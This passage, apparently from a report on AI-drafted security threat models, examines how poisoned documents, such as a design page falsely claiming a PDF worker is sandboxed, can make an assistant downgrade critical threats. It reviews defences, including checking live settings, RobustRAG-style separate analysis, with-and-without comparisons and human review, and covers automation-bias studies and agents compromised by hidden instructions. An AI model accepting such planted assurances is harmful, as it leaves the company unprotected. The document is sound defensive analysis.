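The first two results contradict the design page, and the third shows how much damage a hijacked worker could do. Threat 1's score returns to 4 × 5 = 20, which is critical. The assistant should receive these results along with the page, for the reason Liu and Gao's tests suggest, and the draft should record the contradiction. The cause may be an out-of-date page, an honest mistake or an attack.

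These sources differ in how much they can prove. The worker's code may show that the program tries to open connections, but not whether a firewall blocks them. Configuration files in the repository show what the operations team meant to deploy, but someone may have changed the running system by hand since then. Live settings are better evidence if the tool reads them from the production system, since a test copy may have different rules. Attempting a connection is the most direct check, but it tests only one address at one moment. An engineer who could change both the settings and the page could defeat all of these checks, but would have to build the sandbox, at least temporarily, to make the false claim pass.

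The tool needs permission to read these settings but not to change them. It also has to distinguish "there is no sandbox" from "the tool lacked permission to check". In the second case the claim remains unverified, and the draft could give both scores: 20 if the worker has no sandbox, 5 if it has one. The company would then rank the threat by the higher score until someone checked. This prevents an unverified sentence from moving the threat to tenth place, while still recording that the protection may exist.

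Thornton comes closest to measuring how much independent evidence helps. Of the four automated defences tested on AI code reviewers, the most effective was running a conventional static analyser and adding its findings to the prompt as points to verify. With this defence, detection reached 96.9%, and the reviewers found 47% of the flaws they had missed without it.

That is probably close to a best case. Thornton had confirmed that the same kind of analyser could detect every flaw in the benchmark, so the hints nearly always contained the answer. Thornton's keyword scoring could also have credited a model that merely repeated a hint. In Liu and Gao's experiment, where the flaws came from real projects, showing deepseek-chat all the true notes from their analyser raised its accuracy by only 2 points. A model may therefore use good evidence in its prompt poorly. For a simple factual matter such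 as a firewall rule, a program could apply the result directly to the score instead of relying on the model to weigh it.

### When nobody has built the system yet

Teams often write threat models before the system exists, because a design is easier to change than a product. At that stage there are no settings to inspect. A sentence such as "the parsing worker runs in a sandbox" may be a firm plan, a hope or a lie, and a reader can't tell which from the document alone.

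The company can treat each protection in the design as a requirement. The threat model would keep threat 1's score at 20 and record that the worker must run in a sandbox with no outgoing connections. It would also list the person responsible and the test that will show this is done, which could be the attempted connection described above. The score would drop when the test passes on the deployed system.

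Turning the protections a document promises into requirements, and testing for them, can expose some false assurances. If the support agent falsely writes that the new worker will have a sandbox, the team will list a sandbox among the things to build, and the test will fail if nobody builds it. The tests won't catch a false statement that another supplier will read the invoices, because that removes the worker from the analysis and the team never writes requirements for it. To catch this, the team would need to repeat the threat model against the finished system and look for components that the design never mentioned.

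Some claims in a new design are about things that already exist. For example, the page might state that the company's hosting platform sandboxes every program by default. The platform is already running, so an engineer can check that claim before anyone writes the worker.

### Analysing documents separately

Many claims will remain that nobody can check without a lot of work. For these, the company can at least have the assistant analyse each document separately and then combine the results, so that one document doesn't affect how the assistant interprets all the others.

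The idea comes from RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer the question once for each group. One version then extracts the keywords from each answer and discards those that appear in too few answers. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. A poisoned passage can corrupt only its own group's answer, and repeating a keyword within that answer doesn't help the attacker, because each answer counts only once toward a keyword's total.

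This design can provide a mathematical guarantee, which ordinary testing can't. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question decided by majority vote. If the honest passages put one answer ahead by more votes than there are poisoned passages, the poisoned passages can't change the winner, however they are worded. Xiang and colleagues tested a small model, Mistral 7B, with one poisoned passage in ten, and could guarantee correct short answers to 38% of questions about recent news. Without an attack, the system answered 71% correctly, about the same as ordinary RAG.

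For threat models, the important choice is how many separate analyses must list a threat before the final draft includes it. Suppose the assistant analyzes the invoice company's five documents separately and lists threat 1, the worst threat, for three of them (the design page, the data-flow diagram and the vulnerability feed). The support agent then alters the design page so that the analysis of that page no longer lists the threat. Because two analyses still list it, the threat stays in the final draft if one listing is enough, but this single edit removes it if the rule requires three.

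Neither rule helps if the poisoned document was the only source for a threat. For example, the design page may be the only place that describes who can use the admin console. If the agent rewrites that passage, the analysis will miss threat 10, the console's failure to check that a user is staff.

More generally, if *r* documents reveal a threat and the rule requires *t*, an attacker has to alter r − t + 1 of them to remove it. To add a false threat, the attacker has to plant it in *t* documents. For a threat that three documents reveal, the two kinds of attack pull in opposite directions:

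| Analyses that must list a threat | Documents to alter to remove it | Documents to alter to add a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Removing a real threat does more damage than adding a false one, which favours keeping every threat that any analysis lists. But this rule produces false alarms even without an attacker. Of the service's 33 combinations of component and STRIDE category, 21 contain no threat worth recording. Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly listing a threat for any one of those 21, and that the errors are independent. Over five analyses, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the final draft would contain nearly five false threats on average. Requiring two analyses to list a threat reduces that to about one false threat in every two drafts, and requiring three almost eliminates them. The 5% is invented,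 but false alarms will always accumulate under the most inclusive rule as the number of documents grows.

Combining the scores also requires a rule, because the poisoned page may leave threat 1 on the list with a score of 5. If the other two analyses score it 20, taking the highest score keeps it critical, while averaging the three gives 15, which is one band lower.

Later work has found weaknesses in the original method. When Yu and colleagues tested RobustRAG against the newer attack, its answers endorsed the false claim in 14.3% of cases, about half the rate for undefended RAG. On a set of scientific claims, the rate was 44%. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords loses a lot of information and works poorly for complex output. In a threat model, for example, the keyword "sandbox" could survive whether the separate answers said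 the worker has a sandbox or said it doesn't.

Instead of counting keywords, Shen and colleagues get a separate answer from each document and look for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. When two sets are equally large, they prefer the one with more reliable documents. Their method suits web searches, where many pages address the same question. At the invoice company, only the design page mentions isolation. The other four documents would yield no answer about whether the worker is isolated, so nothing would contradict the false sentence and the method would keep all five documents. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own defence, which makes sense only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones.

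The most serious problem for threat modelling is that facts from different documents often matter only in combination. The README names the PDF library, the feed lists its flaws, and the design page describes what the worker can reach. An analysis based only on the README would have no reason to call threat 1 critical. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer, and Cordon-MAS, which also reads documents one at a time, did worst on questions that required several documents. Larger groups restore some of these connections, but each poisoned document then contaminates more of the material, and putting all five documents in one group makes the method ordinary RAG.

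### Running the analysis with and without disputed documents

A two-pass comparison keeps most of those connections. The company first decides which documents are in dispute. These might be documents that people outside the responsible team can edit, and any that describe a protection nobody has confirmed. The assistant reads the remaining documents together and drafts a threat model from them. It then drafts another with the disputed documents added, and a program lists every threat that the addition removed or downgraded.

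If the design page is the disputed document, the list might look like this:

| Threat | Without the design page | With it | Passage that led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A malicious PDF takes over the worker | 4 × 3 = 12, high | 1 × 5 = 5, low | The worker is isolated and has no network access |
| 3. A PDF makes the worker reveal internal addresses | 3 × 2 = 6, medium | 1 × 2 = 2, low | The same sentence |

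The first pass rates threat 1 as high instead of critical because the assistant wasn't given the design page, which shows that the worker can read every invoice. A first draft will usually miss details like this, so the company still needs the second. The disputed page can add threats or raise scores without a check, but if it lowers a score, the higher one stands until someone has checked the passage in the last column. The false protection, which was one plausible detail in an entry near the bottom of the complete draft, accounts for both lines on this list.

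Liu and Gao's "commit" strategy is the nearest tested equivalent. The model judged each function without any notes, then received the notes and reconsidered. This raised accuracy with true notes by 5 points (p = 0.023). Under false assurances, it recovered only 5 points of detection, compared with 13 for separate verification on the same development functions. A model can still abandon its own judgement after reading a false assurance. Differences found in the comparison should therefore go to a person or be checked against the deployed system, and the model should not be able to resolve them in favour of the document.

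Some entries will be due to chance. If each of the twelve threats appears in 90% of drafts, an average of about one threat per comparison will be in the first draft but missing from the second (12 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1). Running each pass several times would reduce this. The company could instead give the assistant its first draft and ask only for changes, each with the passage that justifies it. This takes fewer runs, but the second draft may repeat the first one's mistakes.

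Honest documents will produce entries too, because every real protection lowers some threat. The list could be long at first for a well-defended system. Once someone has confirmed that a protection is in place on the running system, later comparisons can omit it until the document or the relevant settings change, so most of the checking happens in the first few runs.

The comparison can't recover information that an attacker has overwritten. If the support agent replaced the passage about the admin console, threat 10 would be missing from both drafts and the list would show no change. To catch that, the company would also have to run the assistant on the last approved version of the page, which it would need to have kept.

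## What human reviewers can catch

Several of these safeguards end with a question for a person to answer. The invoice company might go further and have a security engineer approve every draft before anyone acts on it. If the engineer knows that the parsing worker has no sandbox, they can catch the error even though the assistant believed the support agent's sentence.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study in which people review a threat model drafted from poisoned documents. The evidence comes from doctors using prescribing software, developers reading AI code reviews, and people working with AI agents on everyday tasks.

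### The case for a human reviewer

The case for human review rests on the assumption that the reviewer knows the system, reads closely, notices what is missing and has the authority to reject the draft.

A reviewer's main advantage over the assistant is knowledge of the system. The operations engineer who deployed the worker could reject the false sentence in seconds. But the person who approves threat models is often a security specialist who covers many systems and may know the worker only from the design page. A small company that uses an assistant because it has no specialist may have nobody better able to catch the error.

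In the survey *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), security practitioners said they checked a model's findings against published standards, compared them with other tools' results and reproduced suspected flaws in isolation. People's accounts of their own care may be unreliable, though. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people tasks to complete with AI agents that the researchers had compromised, mostly through poisoned material. Beforehand, 76% said they often checked AI output, but this group noticed the attacks about as often as the others did (8.3% against 8.2%).

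Reviewers who read closely can also look for the wrong kind of error. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors but more quality or consistency problems in code labelled as AI-written. A reviewer with the same expectations might edit the wording of threat 1's entry but leave its score unchanged.

An experienced threat modeller may well notice a gap, because a program that opens strangers' PDFs is a familiar danger. They might ask why the malicious PDF ranks only tenth, but the poisoned draft justifies the ranking with the false detail that the worker is isolated. In the workshop slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues propose that a useful description should suggest a fix, argue why the threat matters and fit the system at hand. The false detail is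 about this particular worker, so it makes the entry fit the system better than a generic warning would, and the entry may look like better work.

A reviewer who can reject a draft still needs a reason that a project manager will accept, and "this score seems low" is a weak reason when the entry cites a company document. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI-assisted safety engineering, Siddique (2026) predicts that managers who see an AI finish a draft in minutes will cut the time allowed for the analysis. Rejecting the draft also doesn't correct the design page, so the next draft may repeat the error.

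### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the aid missed

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to overlook what it fails to flag. It leads people to make commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not mention it. A reviewer who accepts the low score for threat 1 makes a commission error. If the poisoned page says that the company has retired the worker and the draft leaves out threats 1 to 3, a reviewer who approves the draft makes an omission error.

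*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) studied how 26 general practitioners responded to computer advice. Each doctor prescribed for 20 invented cases, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The advice was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after the doctors saw the advice, but in 5.2% of cases a doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

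That small percentage understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because only 156 of the 520 cases came with wrong advice. The doctors switched in 5.2% of the 520 cases, or 27. If all 27 switches followed wrong advice, and the doctors started out right as often in those 156 cases as in the rest, they had about 79 right answers there and gave up roughly a third of them. An attacker who can choose where the advice is wrong can exploit that higher rate, whatever happens to the average.

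*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of error. The researchers had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous medicine on the list. The software gave no alerts for some patients, correctly flagged the dangerous medicine for others, and for the rest flagged a safe medicine but not the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

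| Software | Cases where students missed the dangerous medicine | Cases where students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

The students did much worse with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though a way to check them was one click away. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no significant difference, so protecting reviewers from interruptions may not help much.

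The 78% needs careful interpretation because every case with a missing alert also had a false one, which may have drawn attention away from the dangerous medicine. An attacker could produce the same combination by hiding threat 1 and inventing weaknesses elsewhere.

These aids were much simpler than a language model. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review article, describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when a state-of-the-art language model was wrong.

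### Why a missing threat is harder to see

In Lyell and colleagues' study, false alerts changed the students' behaviour more than missing alerts did (a rise of 57 percentage points against 29). The students still missed dangerous medicines more often than they left out safe ones, because people overlook many problems even without an aid. Reviewers can check the component, claim and source given in a threat model entry, but they have to think of missing threats themselves.

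Suppose the poisoned page says that the company has retired the parsing worker, which leaves nine correct entries in the draft. A diligent reviewer could check the 18 other combinations of component and STRIDE category that the draft still covers and correctly find nothing worth recording. They would recover threat 1 only by asking whether the list of components is complete, and no entry in the draft gives them a reason to ask.

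Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. These developers kept 89% of the issues it raised. They also concentrated on the lines it had commented on, and their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

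Developers who started from GPT-4's list and developers who worked unaided both found a median of 50% of the planted problems. The first group added little to GPT-4's list. If GPT-4 and a developer had worked separately, and their findings were independent, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). The true figure would probably be lower, since people and models tend to find the same easy problems, but starting from the AI's list seems to have kept developers from contributing much of what they could.

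Siddique offers an explanation in four parts. A draft suggests what kinds of hazard to think about. Checking its entries takes time the reviewer could spend looking for others, and Siddique estimates that it takes 60% to 70% of their effort. A reviewer who thinks of a new hazard may doubt it because the AI left it out. Pressure to finish quickly makes all of this worse. In Siddique's model the four effects multiply, so if each left a reviewer with 80% of their ability to find hazards, only 41% would remain (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values for threat modelling.

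The experiments closest to threat-model review test whether people can reject false threats on a list, but not whether they would notice that a real threat was missing. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed a study in which people judge a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus, with or without a data-flow diagram and advice from ChatGPT. They piloted it with 41 master's students. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a similar mixture of real and fabricated threats. Students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages, judged the threats no better when they also had a data-flow diagram.

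### People working with a compromised assistant

Li and colleagues come closest to testing people whose AI has read poisoned material, although none of their tasks was threat modelling. In one task, an agent ranked job applicants after reading a CV with a hidden instruction. In another, an agent assessed code that contained a poisoned comment. Each participant did three of the nine tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

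With a general notice at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert). The comparison between warnings is uncertain because the paper's methods section reports about 100 people per group, while its results list 183, 60 and 60. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants. The difference could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that their expertise protected them.

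Interrupting people helped most when they could easily check the answer. In the web-search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In a task about choosing transport, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Confirming a sandbox is more like the transport task for a reviewer who can't see the worker's settings.

The alerts also appeared only after something had detected suspicious output. A plain false sentence about a sandbox would probably not trigger one. Some participants who missed the attacks said the alerts made them feel safer, so a tool that displays warnings about hidden instructions could make a reviewer less suspicious of everything else.

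### Why reading the source may not help

A careful reviewer might compare the draft with the design page, which would reveal a sentence that the assistant had misread or made up. If the page itself is false, the comparison wouldn't show it, because the draft would match the page. "The parsing worker runs in a sandbox" looks like ordinary documentation to anyone who doesn't know how the team deployed the worker. The accurate citation may even reassure the reviewer.

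The reviewer and the model read different words in some files. A PDF contains both instructions for drawing a page and text that software can extract, and the two can differ, as they did in Howard's algebra quiz. A company can't simply ban this text layer, because people need it to search documents and use screen readers.

The tool could instead show reviewers the text the model received beside an image of the page, and mark any passage that appears only in the text. A model might help find such passages, since both assistants in Howard's test detected the mismatch. The comparison would expose a hidden component or requirement, but not a false sentence that is visible on the page.

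### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people rely too much on an answer once they have seen it, one remedy is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people recruited online. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

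Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they asked. The table combines the three designs and covers only the first step, identifying the ingredient.

| Help from the AI | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
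|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that made people think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The designs that made people think reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found these designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong.

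The explanations in that experiment didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found that explanations can help under the right conditions. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. How much they over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain. Checking the explanation "The design page describes a sandbox" takes work, while an engineer could check a link to the worker's live firewall rule in a minute.

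Buçinca and colleagues' participants also had true evidence for their own answers, because they could see the meal. A threat-model reviewer may not. A reviewer who prepares by reading the poisoned design page will start from the same false sentence as the assistant. Thinking first protects people from mistakes the AI makes by itself, but it protects them from a false source only if they know something the source doesn't contain.

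### Four ways to organise the review

The invoice company could divide the work between people and the assistant in several ways. The times below are rough guesses for one draft with twelve threats.

| Review design | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the finished report | Obvious mistakes and generic padding | The sandbox, and the retired worker | 30 minutes |
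| List threats before seeing the report | A missing worker, or a surprisingly low score for malicious PDFs | Any false statement the reviewer also relied on | 2 to 3 hours |
| Have the component's owner confirm each credited protection | The sandbox | Components and threats that the draft leaves out, and lies by the owner | 10 minutes per protection, plus days of waiting |
| Examine only threats that were removed or downgraded | Threats 1 and 3, and the passage that lowered them | Threats absent from both drafts | 20 minutes for two threats, more on first use |

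Having a reviewer approve the finished report takes the least work of the review designs and is the most prone to automation bias. It still has some value, because the reviewer may happen to know the worker. But it also puts a person's name on the draft, which can make matters worse if later readers take the approval as evidence that someone checked the sandbox.

Listing threats before reading the AI's draft preserves the reviewer's own ideas. The reviewer would write down the components and the five or six worst threats, from memory or after talking to the engineers, and then compare that list with the draft. The list would probably include "Malicious PDF takes over the parsing worker", and the reviewer would easily notice if the draft had no parsing worker. Tufano and colleagues suggest something similar for code review, with reviewers seeing the AI's comments only after they have submitted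 their own.

Staff may resist this design. In the field experiment *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden generally preferred a tool that showed the AI's review at the start to one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The company could therefore reserve the slower method for systems like this one, where a single file could expose every customer's invoices.

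The worker's owner is the person most likely to know that the sandbox doesn't exist. "Please confirm that the worker is isolated" invites a quick yes, while "What stops the worker from opening an outgoing connection?" makes the owner recall the facts. Asking to see the setting itself is better still. However, the owner sees only the protections that the draft relies on. If a page falsely says that the company has retired the worker, the draft has no protection for anyone to confirm, and reviewers may have no owner to ask. A dishonest owner could also confirm a false claim.

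In a short review, reviewers do best to examine only the threats that were removed or downgraded. Comparing the drafts made with and without the disputed documents shows which threats are missing from one draft, so reviewers don't have to think of them unaided. A reviewer's own list might recover some threats missing from both drafts.

These designs also work together. Comparing the drafts would single out the sentence about isolation, and the security engineer would ask the worker's owner whether it is true. The owner would answer one factual question instead of reading a whole report, and the engineer would not have to guess about a system that somebody else runs.

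### Whether the assistant still saves time

An assistant may hardly be worth having if people must check everything it writes, and Tufano and colleagues' results support this concern. Developers who started from an AI review saved no time, even when the researchers gave them one that listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The time the assistant saves depends on how many claims people check. If writing the threat model by hand takes *H* hours, and people check *n* claims at *t* hours each, the assistant saves about *H* − *nt* hours. Suppose the work takes 16 hours by hand and each check takes 10 minutes. Checking all 60 factual claims in a draft would take 10 hours, leaving a saving of 6 hours. Checking only the 12 claims that lower a risk would take 2 hours, leaving a saving of 14.

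Reassuring claims matter most because a false assurance, unlike a false alarm, gives nobody a reason to investigate. Liu and Gao recommend the same priority for AI code auditors, which tend to accept assurances and dispute alarms. In a threat model, the claims to check include those stating that a protection is in place, that a threat is unlikely, or that a component has been removed or is another team's responsibility.

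Checking only the claims that lower a risk can miss some attacks. If an attacker buries threat 1 under dozens of invented weaknesses, each false claim raises a risk, so nobody checks it before the engineers start work. If a description omits the worker's access to the file store, it may contain no claim that looks like an assurance, which leaves the reviewer nothing to check. It would help in both cases if the reviewer spent an hour or two writing their own short list of the worst threats.

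Reviewers may also lose interest if nearly every protection they check turns out to be real. Li and colleagues found that good experiences with an agent made some people less careful, and they propose training people with simulated attacks. The invoice company could occasionally add a false protection to a copy of a draft and record whether the reviewer catches it. This would measure how well the company's own review works, which no published experiment can do. Someone would have to delete the altered copy afterwards so that the assistant doesn't read it as context for the next draft.
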